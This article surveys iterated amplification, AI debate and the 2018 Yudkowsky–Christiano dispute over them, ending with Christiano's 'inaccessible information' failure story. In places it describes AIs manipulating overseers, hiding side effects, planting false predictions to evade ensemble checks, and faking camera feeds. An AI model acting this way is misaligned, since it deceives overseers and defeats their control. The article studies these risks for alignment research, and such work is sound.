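# The builder-breaker counterexample game and the dispute over iterated amplification

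## Iterated amplification, debate and what it would mean to break them

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training artificial intelligence (AI) systems to do work that no person could do or check unaided, while keeping them aligned, meaning that they act as the people in charge of them would want. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed the method and worked on it at OpenAI in 2018. Critics and proponents argued over it for years without agreeing on what would refute it. From 2021, Christiano and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit he founded, instead used an explicit game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker describes a plausible case where it fails. Cryptographers have long played similar games, but they define exactly what counts as a successful attack before they start.

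### How iterated amplification works

Machine learning needs a training signal, a measure of how good each of a model's answers is. The rules of Go supply one automatically, and a person can supply one by labelling photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks that have neither kind of signal, such as setting economic policy or designing a city's transit system. Waiting ten years to see how the transit system performs is far too slow. The model could instead be trained on a stand-in such as reported user satisfaction, but if it pursues high ratings hard enough, it may get them by manipulating users.

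Their way out is to let the human overseer use the AI as staff. Call the human H and the model X. Training goes round a loop:

1. H receives a question and, instead of answering at once, poses a sub-question. A copy of X answers it. H reads the answer and poses another, up to some fixed number, and then writes an answer to the original question. This is the amplification step.
2. X trains on the result. It learns to produce H's final answer directly from the original question, with no sub-questions in between. This is distillation.
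3. H takes the improved X as the new helper, and the loop starts again.

At first X answers at random, so H ignores it and answers whatever a person can answer alone. X learns to copy those simple answers. H can then use X's answers to work out slightly harder questions, X learns those too, and so on. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how H chooses sub-questions and combines answers, and it generates most of the training data.

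Ajeya Cotra's explainer, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, compares the loop to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. In AlphaGo Zero, a neural network suggests moves, a search procedure consults the network many times to find better ones, and the network then trains to predict what the search would choose. The comparison fits the mechanism, but it omits the important fact that amplification has no outside standard like the rules of Go, which determine who won. In amplification, the standard for a good answer is implicit in how the human divides the question and combines the results.

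A small example illustrates the power this is supposed to yield. Suppose H must decide which of two transit designs is better, and anyone given a question asks exactly three sub-questions. H asks which design is more useful, which costs less, and what risks each carries. The helper given the usefulness question asks whose needs each design serves, how many passengers it can carry, and how often it will be out of service. Each of these questions splits into three more. The tree has 3 sub-questions at its first level, 9 at its second and 27 at its third, for a total of 39. In general, with *k* sub-questions per question and depth *d*, the total is *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ᵈ.

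If distillation copied perfectly, the tree behind a single answer would grow by one level per round:

| Round | What H's helpers can do | Depth of the tree | Sub-questions in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing useful | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Answer as H would alone | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | Answer as H would with three helpers | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | Answer as H would with a tree of twelve | 3 | 39 |

H asks at most three sub-questions in any round, but a tree twenty levels deep would contain more than five billion. This is the sense in which Christiano and colleagues hope the final model will approximate "an exponentially large team" of copies of the human. Nobody runs the whole tree, because each round of training folds the levels below into a single model. Christiano calls the tree continued without limit HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". The tree describes the training data, and the trained model need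 not reason in the same way. Christiano and colleagues expect it to find shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole, and they count this as a strength because solving pieces separately is often inefficient.

### The two claims it rests on

The first claim is that hard thinking can be split into small pieces. Christiano and colleagues need only a modest version of this for any one round. If ten copies working together do ten per cent better than one copy alone, X has something to learn from. The copies can work one after another, so a task need not be parallel. Human organizations outperform individuals despite office politics, which the copies would not have. Cotra states a far stronger version, in which a person above some threshold of general ability, given unlimited time and memory and assistants of similar intelligence, could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent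 system could solve, and at least some human experts are above that threshold. The modest version does not imply the strong one, because gains can shrink from round to round and approach a ceiling, in which case amplification would work for a while and then stop.

The 2018 experiments provide only limited evidence on this. X trained on five puzzles, one of which was to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated up to 64 times. To find the result of 2*k* shuffles, one can ask where the item is after *k*, then ask the same question again from there. X learned all five puzzles almost as fast as a model that trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to decompose a question, while the ordinary method needed tens of millions of labelled examples. That is decent evidence that the loop is stable. But a hand-written algorithm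 replaced the human, and the paper acknowledges that its results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

The second claim is that alignment survives both the splitting and the training. As Cotra sets it out, the splitting is safe only if many calls to an aligned helper never add up to a system that pursues something nobody asked for. The training is safe only if the new model behaves as its overseer would have, without picking up aims of its own. The reasoning has the form of a mathematical induction: the human is aligned and each step preserves alignment, so the last model is aligned however capable it has become. The conclusion doesn't follow if any step fails to preserve alignment. Even ordinary mistakes accumulate. If each of the forty answers in the example above (the 39 and the final one) has an independent one per cent chance of being wrong, and all of them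 matter, the final answer is right only about two times in three. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this, in which accuracy fell slightly with each further level of depth. A flaw in the model's aims could be worse than a random mistake, because every copy would share it.

### Debate

Debate, proposed for the same class of tasks, sets AIs against each other. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each model is trained to win. In the paper's example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali; Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange follows only one path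 through the tree of possible arguments, but because each side picks its strongest line, the result is evidence about the whole tree. This depends on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper also proves that, in the idealized case of perfect play, a judge that is a fast (polynomial-time) algorithm can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, even if solving them directly would take exponentially long. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, for roughly this class of problems, the number of times the judge must consult the transcript grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, described debate in an interview with Filan (2021) as a close relative of amplification. Both break a question into sub-questions,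 but in amplification an independent copy of the model answers each one, while in debate the answers come from a debater who already has a side to defend.

### Competitiveness and the unaligned benchmark

Safety alone is easy to achieve, since an AI that refuses every request will not manipulate anybody. Christiano therefore asks that an aligned system also be competitive with the "unaligned benchmark", the system its developers would have built if they had ignored safety. The aligned system must do the work about as well and need few extra resources. For example, if reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to maximize a reward) on user ratings would produce a strong transit planner, that planner is the benchmark. An aligned planner that needed ten times the computation would not be competitive, however trustworthy it was. The concern is that developers with rivals will choose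 the system that needs fewer resources.

Amplification includes distillation largely for this reason. Consulting forty helpers for every answer would take about forty times as much computation as consulting one, and a deeper tree would be infeasible. The finished product is a single model, so Cotra thinks it reasonable to expect that running it will take about as much computation as running any other model, though she leaves open how much training will take. In the puzzle experiments, training took about twice the computation per question and somewhat more steps. Irving and colleagues want the same for debate, and hope that its debaters will be about as strong as agents trained with no safety measures.

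A scheme can thus fail because it behaves badly or because it is too expensive to compete, and it is easy to fix one problem by worsening the other. For example, using a real human at every node of the tree removes the worries about distillation but makes the scheme uncompetitive. A defence of amplification has to show that the same version of the scheme both behaves well and can compete.

### What a break is in cryptography

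Modern cryptography tries to leave behind an approach that lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh (2023) call "design-break-patch", in which somebody invents a cipher, somebody else cracks it, and the inventor fixes the flaw and waits for the next attack. Katz and Lindell's textbook puts exact definitions of security first among the principles that replaced this approach, ahead of precisely stated assumptions and rigorous proofs. Such a definition consists of a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may do, and a security goal, which specifies what the attacker must not achieve. A break is an attack that stays within the threat model and defeats the goal.

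Take public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. The encrypted message, or ciphertext, should reveal nothing about the original. As that is awkward to state mathematically, cryptographers use an equivalent definition in the form of a game, which the blog post *Why IND-CPA implies randomized encryption* sets out as follows:

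1. A challenger generates the two keys and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length and sends them to the challenger.
3. The challenger picks one of the two by a fair coin toss, encrypts it, and returns the ciphertext.
4. The attacker guesses which message it was, and wins if the guess is right.

Blind guessing wins half the time, so security is measured by the attacker's advantage, the distance between the probability of winning and ½. A scheme is secure if every attacker with limited computing time has a negligible advantage. Goldberg (2017) teaches a version for secret-key encryption, where there is no public key to give the attacker, but the attacker does get sample messages with their ciphertexts.

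Now suppose a designer offers a scheme in which the same message always yields the same ciphertext. The attacker submits "sell" and "hold", encrypts both words with the public key, and checks which result matches the ciphertext that came back. The attacker wins with probability 1 and has an advantage of ½, the largest possible.

The definition lets the attacker choose the messages, and the designer accepted it before the game began, so he can't dismiss the attack by objecting that real eavesdroppers seldom know that a message is one of two words. Anyone who doubts the attack can run it and count the wins. The designer can change the scheme by mixing fresh random bits into every encryption, then submit the new one to the same game. It may well lose again. The same post describes one widely known randomized method as "very broken". People can still argue over whether the definition gives the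 attacker enough power, but that is a separate question from whether this scheme meets it. Cryptographers want proofs because a scheme with no known attack may still be insecure.

### What amplification lacked

Nobody could play such a game against amplification in 2018, because there was no fixed algorithm to attack. Cotra calls the scheme a template, with slots for amplification and distillation procedures that nobody had fully specified and that relied on capabilities nobody yet had. Christiano and colleagues used supervised learning from H's answers in their experiments, but suspected that many important applications would instead use those answers to define a reward. Many of the proposals in Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) used the same basic framework, each with its own additions. It is reasonable to research a family of methods, but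 a family is hard to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a flaw found in one version is avoided by another.

Failure had no definition either. Cotra's list of conditions, which she considers probably necessary but probably not sufficient, includes "robustly preserves alignment". The list does not specify how a system must behave to count as having lost its alignment, how far-fetched the circumstances may be, or how much extra cost is too much. Two people could therefore agree on every detail of a story about an amplified system and still disagree on whether it counted as evidence against the method.

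And no one was in the position of the challenger, who knows how the coin fell. The puzzle experiments had an answer key because they used puzzles that a computer can solve. Amplification is meant for questions without an answer key, and Christiano and Amodei, presenting it for OpenAI, described their work so far as preliminary. Debate was in a slightly better position. Its theorem has a fixed protocol and an algorithm as the judge. Irving and colleagues regard the theorem as only an analogy, but they treat the claim about lying as an empirical one, which experiments with human judges could test. Amplification could not yet be run at the scale that mattered, and whether a described failure was realistic remained a matter of opinion among the people already arguing about it.

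## The 2018 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano over amplification

On 16 March 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote down his objections to amplification. MIRI published the notes almost unedited as *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018), with Christiano's replies inserted at the points they answered. Although the two had discussed the scheme at length in person, Yudkowsky warned that he might be attacking a straw version of it, and he did not claim he could state Christiano's view in terms Christiano would accept.

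Yudkowsky's overall complaint was that he could not see "any concrete setup and consistent simultaneous setting of the variables" in which the scheme worked. The variables include how long each helper works, how clever the helper is, how closely the model copies the human, and whether anyone can trust the AI that does the copying. When he raised a difficulty, Christiano would give an answer that addressed it but, in Yudkowsky's view, made another worse. For instance, a person with a month could learn a subject properly, but training needs many examples of finished work, and nobody can collect enough person-months. If each person works for only one day, enough examples can be collected, but the person may not have time to learn the subject.

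### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who speaks no Chinese, shut in a room with rules for turning Chinese questions into Chinese answers. Searle concluded that nothing in the room understands Chinese. Yudkowsky argued instead that the room as a whole can understand Chinese though the man does not, and that the man therefore has no influence over what it says. If the room orders a meal, the man's taste in food will not affect the order.

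In an earlier conversation, Christiano had described amplification before distillation as people who each live for a single day and pass around the phone numbers of other such people, while nobody holds the overall plan. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", which Christiano seemed to find amusing and perhaps not inappropriate. The problem is that a person's good intentions apply only to what that person understands. If thousands of decent clerks carry out a calculation that none of them can follow, their decency does not carry over to the result, even if each clerk may depart from the rules at will. Yudkowsky therefore asked for a premise, beyond the parts being aligned, that would make the whole aligned.

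Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system is aligned because its parts are. He thought a system becomes misaligned because some process in it optimizes for something nobody wanted. He hoped to build weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in a way that adds capability without introducing one, and repeat. One commenter objected that every organization faces pressure towards misalignment, since even human employees pursue their own interests. Christiano answered that he had stated a goal and had not claimed to have reached it. He listed several sources of harmful optimization that he was still struggling with, including ideas that spread through the simulated people because they are good at spreading. He added that someone could fairly say his writings gave no real reason for optimism about these.

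Yudkowsky also thought that the lack of an outside standard undermined the comparison with DeepMind's Go programs. He described a network that picks slightly better Go moves the longer it runs, and a second network that learns to jump straight to the state the first one reaches after 100 steps and then runs for 200 more. If the original network stops improving, so does the chain of copies, because nothing outside the chain measures whether the moves are good. In the same way, amplified people can become only as wise as they would be with unlimited time. Christiano accepted this limit but did not think it a strong objection, because he expected even people who work only briefly to converge eventually on good enough answers.

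### Inventing an algorithm in one-day shifts

Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name a task that would defeat such a system. Yudkowsky chose the invention of Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives (how the slope of the error changes) without computing the full table of them, the Hessian. In his version, each helper starts the day knowing arithmetic, can learn algebra by evening, and works for only that day. He asked how a sequence of such helpers could invent the method.

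Yudkowsky wanted a task without a simple human metaphor. Acceleration gives a layman some idea of a second derivative, but no similar comparison would let someone who doesn't know calculus use second derivatives in an engineering design. The only way he could see for the helpers to do such a task was to work through the steps of a computer program they did not understand, like an immortal dog trained to operate a machine. That program would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), and no helper would know its goals. He had also gathered that the helpers in the realistic version would be less intelligent than an average person, and he was not sure that people with an IQ of 90 who live for one day would ever invent the wheel.

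Christiano proposed to run the experiment, though not on this task, since devising new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. He thought amplification could do things that seemed harder to him, but he did not know Yudkowsky's expectations well enough to say which tasks Yudkowsky would find hard, so he did not name a specific test.

Yudkowsky saw one other way the aggregate might become clever, which was to search for whatever answers its short-lived members approved of most. A system much smarter than those members would learn to manipulate them. Christiano fully agreed that this would leave him with the problem he started with. Amplification works only if capability can grow without that kind of search, and he traced the disagreement to whether cognitive work can be decomposed. He hoped they could find simple tasks on which their intuitions differed, and then try them.

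In the comments under the post, one reader doubted that any safe decomposition could replace a year of a scientist's general reasoning. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists who think for a week each, one after another, could really not match one scientist who thinks for a year. The reader conceded that they probably could, but still doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, despite having about ten thousand times as much thinking time in total. Each newcomer must first learn what the others have found. A scientist with a week can spend a day or two on this and still have time to contribute, but nobody can learn the current state of a science in ten minutes. With only ten minutes each, the scientists would be "human transistors" in a machine they did not understand, and the knowledge would exist only in the pattern of their messages.

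Christiano suggested dividing the knowledge as well as the work, so that different people represent different constraints on a theory. He asked for examples of knowledge that could not be split in this way. He already had one, credited to the researcher Wei Dai, of a skill that practice has encoded in a particular brain and that short questions cannot draw out. He was willing to lose such skills if the system could learn afresh from data, and he considered it an open question whether the system could then reach an arbitrarily high level of sophistication. By then both sides agreed that thinking can be split to some extent, but they disagreed about how small the pieces could be. Nobody had measured what happens when each piece is limited to a week, a day or ten minutes.

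### X and only X

Despite his doubts, Yudkowsky found one idea in amplification exciting. An AI that imitated a human exactly would be exactly as aligned as that human. The same is not true of an AI that maximizes a human's approval. He introduced the X-and-only-X problem to explain why this mattered.

Suppose a developer asks an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. The developer can run the program on many scrambled cubes and count its moves, so it is easy to train the AI on this score. The resulting program solves every cube, but it also manipulates the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals. Solving cubes is X, the property the developer can test, and the signals are Y, an extra effect the test doesn't measure. The developer wants a program optimized only for X, but no simple score measures the absence of every possible Y. A careful team must therefore solve new basic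 problems that a careless team can skip by training on the score immediately. Yudkowsky thought it extremely plausible that difficulties of this kind would together add two years to a project.

Exact imitation would avoid the problem, because a person who would not hide a transmitter in a program has no exact copy that would. Christiano agreed, and then said that he thought exact imitation implausible and had not planned to rely on it. He had two other measures in mind:

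- **Informed oversight.** An overseer smarter than the model examines its actions for hidden purposes, with some access to the model's internal workings. The two might, for instance, share weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves.
- **Reliability.** Developers look for situations in which the model is especially likely to do harm, or prove that it will not, or understand its internals well enough to see why it will not.

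The smarter overseer would come from amplification, in which the human and the current model together oversee the training of the next model. Each round relies only on the rounds before it, so the reply is not circular. But the defence against hidden side effects then depends on amplification having worked so far, which Yudkowsky had just disputed. Christiano called both measures hard problems but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either.

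### How exact the imitation must be

The safety of an inexact copy depends on how it differs from Christiano. Yudkowsky thought a copy that behaved just like Christiano with five fewer IQ points would be pretty safe from hidden transmitters. A copy whose outputs were only numerically close to his would quickly lose that protection, because a clever adversary can do a lot with small changes. A copy that only passed for human under questioning would give no protection, because it could contain any Y that people cannot detect.

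He also argued that exact imitation is harder than superior ability. Playing Go enough like the master Shusaku to fool a scholar takes more skill than beating him. A person is far smarter than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could imitate a human exactly would need all of the human's abilities as well as its own, and Yudkowsky did not see how it could be less than a superintelligence. Its developers would then have a powerful, untrusted AI before the first round of amplification. They might also have to wait for it while rivals could already build cruder but dangerous systems. If they instead made the imitation rough enough for a weak, harmless AI to manage, he feared that the thing it imitated would no longer be very intelligent, or human, or known to be aligned.

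Christiano said that he totally agreed with Yudkowsky about perfect imitation. His copies would "mess up all over the place", and amplification would have to cope with the loss of competence, but he wanted even a much duller copy to do no harmful optimization. His approach therefore depended entirely on oversight and reliability. Christiano wrote that if Yudkowsky could convince him that either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

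### A million predictors

Suppose the developers must rely on a powerful AI they do not trust to imitate a human faithfully. As Yudkowsky remembered it, Christiano had once sketched a remedy in which the developers train a million different predictors of human behaviour, enough that at least one has the simple goal of predicting faithfully. They look for cases where the predictions differ, find out what a real human does in those cases, and drop the unfaithful predictors. Using a million predictors instead of one takes a million times as much computation.

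The scheme also uses up human labour, and Yudkowsky estimated how much. His reasoning, with the intermediate arithmetic filled in, runs as follows:

1. An uncompressed bureaucracy sends about a quadrillion (10¹⁵) messages. A hostile predictor wants a chance to plant false versions of a billion (10⁹) of them, or one in a million.
2. To do so it must take a millionth of its probability away from the messages that a human might really send. It therefore gives each real message a probability lower than an honest predictor would, by a factor of 1 − 10⁻⁶.
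3. Each comparison with a real human shifts the odds against the cheat by that tiny factor. A million comparisons shift them by (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, which is about 1/*e*, so the odds are then only 2.7 to 1.
4. Seven million comparisons give *e*⁷, or roughly 1,100 to 1.
5. Among a million predictors, however, some can gamble on events like coin flips. About a thousand of them would win a 1,000-to-1 advantage by luck. Overcoming that takes another seven million comparisons, for a total of 14 million.

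Each comparison requires a person to think for a day, and 14 million days is more than 38,000 years. Yudkowsky suspected that the developers would have to spend that time again for every bad predictor. He also could not see how to compare the predictors in full, since there are too many possible text messages for any real computer to list.

Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be fatal and thought even a tenfold one "almost totally doomed". He was more hopeful about the number of samples. His best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, a fixed number per bad predictor would be enough, and he described the rest as tricky mathematics, which people are good at. But he had meanwhile become pessimistic about large ensembles for other reasons, including that a million predictors would not be enough. He had suggested ensembles as one of three possible routes to reliability when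 Yudkowsky asked how anyone could solve the problem, and he now had more hope for verification and for transparency, the study of what goes on inside a model. Yudkowsky added a note that, after five more minutes' thought, he perhaps saw a way to use fewer samples.

This calculation was the closest the exchange came to an attack in the cryptographer's sense, because it specified an adversary's powers, a way for the adversary to cheat, and what it would take to catch it. Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed at the end that large ensembles would not work, but this did not rule out amplification, because Christiano had never made it depend on them.

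### Where it ended

Yudkowsky closed with a list of what he would have to believe before he took a practical interest in amplification. AIs that could imitate both people and amplified teams well enough would have to arrive before some other AI ended the world. The imitations would have to keep the goodness of the people they copied. Teams of them would have to be capable of a "pivotal act", an achievement big enough to end the danger from other AI projects, and the members' alignment would have to carry over to the team as a whole. Finally, the developers would need either one powerful AI that they could trust to do the imitating, or a way to get trustworthy work out of many AIs they could not trust, using about 100 vetted people and with a slowdown closer to 20-fold than to a million-fold. Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown was too much.

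Christiano called the difficulties legitimate and largely agreed with Yudkowsky's description of them, but not with his description of Christiano's current views. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody could get an aligned, powerful AGI through amplification without already having an aligned superintelligence. Christiano replied that no one claimed to have finished, and that amplification should be compared with the alternatives, since hidden side effects and harmful optimization trouble every plan that uses large-scale machine learning. MIRI's own research into the theory of rational agents seemed to him to postpone those problems. Yudkowsky conceded that no MIRI paper had aligned an AGI either, and he continued to recommend that donors give Christiano as much money as he could use.

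Rohin Shah, who summarized the exchange in his *Alignment Newsletter*, worried most about decomposition and imperfect imitation, though he was optimistic that experiments could settle the question of decomposition. Curators of the forum LessWrong featured the post as a good example of a high-level conversation about real objections. They wished that Yudkowsky and Christiano had formalized more of it, but acknowledged that this might have doubled the work.

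### Why no objection worked as a break

Unlike the attacker in the encryption game, Yudkowsky had no fixed scheme to attack. When he objected to exact imitation, Christiano answered with informed oversight, and when he objected to the ensemble, Christiano answered with transparency. These replacements were vaguer than the components they replaced. A critic can calculate the resources a million predictors would need, but could not do the same for informed oversight because it did not yet have a size or a procedure. An objection could therefore remove a component without defeating the proposal, and make the proposal harder to criticize.

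They also disagreed, though not quite explicitly, about the burden of proof. Yudkowsky considered the scheme unsafe until someone supplied a true premise from which the alignment of the whole system would follow, so amplification had failed his standard before the conversation began. Christiano treated each difficulty as a research problem until someone showed that it had no solution. Amplification could hardly fail that standard, because nobody can prove that a problem is insoluble before somebody has stated it precisely.

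Both men had named things that would change their minds. Christiano, for example, had said that he would nearly give up if oversight or reliability proved impossible. But nobody could check either man's conditions in 2018, because Yudkowsky's described AIs that did not exist and Christiano's required an impossibility result about two loosely described goals. They had no specific case, described in advance, that both would accept as a defeat. The closest was Yudkowsky's story of the aggregate that learns to manipulate its own members. Christiano agreed at once that this would be a disaster and replied that amplification must avoid it. The story did not settle the dispute because they had not agreed on what would count as failure.

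### A second round, over an agreed description

In July 2018, Alex Zhu tried to set down a fixed version of Christiano's agenda in a long list of questions and answers. Christiano asked him to correct serious errors in the drafts and accepted the final text as a reasonable representation of his views.

Yudkowsky's account had said little about what the copies would be trying to do. In Zhu's description, the AI learns to do what its overseer would approve of in the short term, rather than learning human values in all their detail. Above all, it learns to be "corrigible", meaning roughly that it takes great care over whether it is really helping and checks with its overseer when in doubt. Christiano hoped that corrigibility would tend to repair itself, because a model careful enough about its own mistakes would try to become more careful. Small copying errors then need not pile up from round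 to round. Zhu reported that Christiano would be far more pessimistic about the whole agenda if corrigibility turned out to be unlearnable or fragile.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments, which one reader of his earlier post counted as a repeat of the first exchange. He first asked how far Christiano endorsed Zhu's text, because he did not want to put much effort into arguing with it until he knew. He then guessed at two points of disagreement. The first was whether developers could use labelled examples to train a system to humanlike thought, and still treat the training as a neutral tool, without enormous trouble along the way. The second was whether corrigibility has a simple core that such training would find. He doubted it, because he thought that almost any detailed form of intelligent thought pushes towards non-deference.

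Yudkowsky cited generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces forgeries and another tries to detect them, as evidence on the first point. He suggested that if Christiano were right, these would have worked more or less the first time anyone tried them. Christiano replied that they had, since their inventor said he had them running the night he thought of them. He considered their later instability about what one would expect in theory, and he did not mind a lot of tinkering as long as it could go on alongside the main project and did not grow with the project's cost. He thought Yudkowsky had misread the proposal again on one part of the second point. A reader remarked that most of the progress so far consisted of Christiano vetoing Yudkowsky's interpretations, and asked why the two did not sit down together for a weekend. Christiano's approval of Zhu's text had given critics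 a more stable version of the proposal to address, but it had not led to a test.

### The experiments that followed

The disagreement over decomposition was the only one that both Christiano and outside readers expected experiments to resolve. A commenter on the 2018 post, apparently Christiano, thought there was a good chance that people could learn, with moderate training, to break a task like inventing Hessian-free optimization into tiny pieces without acting as transistors. The commenter expected good demonstrations within one or two years.

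For hard tasks, these would be partial and of two kinds. One would use machine learning to fill in most of the tree of sub-questions, but for a task this hard, machine learning would not be strong enough until very near the end of AI development. The other would rely on people, who would carry out some of the reasoning in full and leave the rest as stubs, where an ordinary person supplies the answer that a whole team of helpers is meant to produce. If somebody challenged a stub, the participants would have to work it out in detail, so a challenger could look for the weakest part of the tree without anyone having to build all of it.

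The puzzle experiments that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei published later in 2018 did not test this, because an algorithm, not a person, split the puzzles. Between 2018 and 2020, the research organization Ought studied whether people who each see only a small part of a problem can solve it together. It called this work "factored cognition".

Two years after the forecast, a reader asked whether the demonstrations had materialized. The forecaster answered, "I think not". He reported reasonable progress on a set of physics questions, which he considered easier than Hessian-free optimization but subject to basically the same problems. He thought enough success on them would satisfy the spirit of his prediction. He was happy with the work overall, though it had gone much more slowly than he had hoped. The delay had changed his mind mostly about people, institutions and getting things done,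 and he accepted that others should draw different conclusions. He invited the reader to check again in another year and to count it as further evidence if even the easy cases looked little better.

The missed date is weak evidence against amplification, because the demonstrations would have been late whether thinking is hard to divide or the experiments were slow to organize. A success would have been evidence about capability, but it would have left X-and-only-X unresolved, since a team can solve a problem in small pieces and still produce a solution with something hidden in it.

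## How amplification's author came to accept a failure story against it

The objection that Christiano came to accept had been only a side issue in his exchange with Yudkowsky. He was willing for amplification to lose the skills that a person's brain acquires through practice, as long as the system could learn afresh from data. But a model that learns from data may acquire knowledge that no person has and no team of helpers can check. In the comments under his post *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021), he recalled discussing this problem at a workshop in about 2016, with translation as the example.

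### Translating without a bilingual

Christiano wrote the example out in full in *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem* (2020). Suppose developers have plenty of text in English and in an alien language, Klingon, but no matched sentences and nobody who speaks both. They train GPT, OpenAI's language model, on a mixture of the two, and it becomes fluent in both. It now seems to have learned enough to explain a Klingon sentence to an English speaker. If a word has no English equivalent, it could say that the word means a small animal, probably something like a frog. The developers need a training signal that rewards the model for trying its best to give such explanations.

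Human feedback won't supply one, because a rater who knows no Klingon cannot tell which of two English explanations is better. Debate doesn't easily supply one either. If one debater claims that "qapla" means "great success" and the other that it means "minor success", they can quote phrases that contain the word, but each is weak evidence, so they would have to average over many. To interpret any one phrase, they must agree on what its other words mean, which may be no easier than the original question. The model may not even be able to make the case, just as people who speak both English and Spanish cannot list all the texts that taught them what a word means.

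Researchers had published methods for translating without matched text. Christiano found them impressive, but they could not explain an uncertain meaning to a user, and he wanted something that would carry over to harder problems. Hiring raters who knew more would not be enough either. Most of what GPT knew came originally from people, but later models would discover things themselves, for instance by writing code and learning what works. Such a model might report a hunch that a business plan will make a lot of money. Users who ignore its hunches may fall behind their competitors, but those who follow them can judge the model only by measured results, and an AI trained on measured results tends to corrupt the measurements. Christiano thought such problems made MIRI's researchers "justifiably skeptical" that scalable alignment was possible.

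Earlier critics had also used translation against amplification, but often to make a different point. Wei Dai worried that amplification would lose an expert translator's skill by cutting a sentence into pieces. Learning from data could replace that skill, but in the Klingon case the problem starts with that learning. One person who had raised translation in a 2016 comment thread was later unsure how closely that version was related to Christiano's.

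### What an overseer would have to know

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano had already tried to define what amplification would need to oversee such a model. The overseer might be HCH, the unlimited tree of humans who consult one another, and the computation it oversees might be a neural network together with the training that produced it. Christiano wanted the overseer to be better informed than the computation about anything the computation could be said to believe. There is no settled way to read beliefs off a computation, so he required this to hold under every reasonable way of doing so. He called this property "ascription universality".

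He defined "better informed" from the viewpoint of an onlooker. Write 𝔼 for the onlooker's expectations, 𝔼ᴬ for A's and 𝔼ᶜ for C's. Then A dominates C if, for every bounded quantity X and every sufficiently simple property Φ of the two sets of beliefs,

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼ᴬ, 𝔼ᶜ)] = 𝔼[𝔼ᴬ[X] | Φ(𝔼ᴬ, 𝔼ᶜ)].

Under this definition, the onlooker keeps trusting A's estimate of X whatever he learns about the beliefs of A and C. If he hears that A predicts 10 and C predicts 20, he expects about 10. The definition matters for safety because C might propose a computer design with a back door that an attacker could use. If the onlooker has reason to think that the back door would work, he also expects A to know about it.

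Christiano found that A would have most trouble with programs that a search had selected because they answered past questions correctly. He considered several kinds. If the program makes deductions from axioms, HCH can follow each deduction, see that the axioms make the past answers likely, and infer by Bayes' rule that the axioms are probably true. But if the program simulates a room containing Alice and Bob atom by atom, HCH can follow the physics and still not know what Alice and Bob are doing. Christiano suggested that HCH also search for "bridging" hypotheses, which connect arrangements of atoms to facts about people. A correct one would explain things HCH already knows about people, so HCH could trust it. He hoped that finding it would not be much harder than finding the physics.

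He called some of this reasoning speculative. He was tentatively optimistic about cases where one reasoning process designs another, because an overseer who understands the first can learn from it why the second should work. He was much more worried about opaque computations that "just work", such as GPT's grasp of Klingon.

### Inaccessible information

Christiano's post *Inaccessible information* (2020) turned these hard cases into a general problem. He calls information accessible if overseers can check it, or if a model that learned only from things they can check would also report it correctly. A prediction of what Alice will say next is accessible because anyone can check it. Her thoughts are probably inaccessible, even though a model that predicts her words well probably represents them in some way. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* gives a scientific example,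 a world that invents machine learning before Newtonian mechanics. A model trained there on a few hundred days of observations might predict the motion of the planets very accurately, and people could check its predictions against the sky every night without learning the laws of motion.

The overseers could also train the model to answer questions about Alice's thoughts, but they could reward it only for answers that seemed plausible and consistent. A model that gave whatever answers it predicted they would favor would score at least as well as one that reported the information it had.

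*My research methodology* retells the resulting story about amplification, debate and similar schemes, which runs as follows:

1. An AI learns to model the world from a large amount of video. Its training searches over many possible physical models by gradient descent (small repeated adjustments that reduce the error) and settles on a good one.
2. The chosen model predicts what a camera will show, but it also predicts events off camera, such as what code is running on someone's computer. These predictions are economically valuable, and nothing else can replace them.
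3. The search was far more complex than anything the trained AI can do while it answers a question. The intermediate results are too many and too complicated for the AI to memorize. So there seems to be no way to split the search into pieces and give them to an assistant or a debater.
4. If the overseers distrust the model and do without it, they are no longer competitive. If they trust it, the AI may find a plan in which computers outside their view eventually hack the cameras and show them a convincing fiction. They will rate that plan highly, because amplification gives them no way to ask what those computers are doing.

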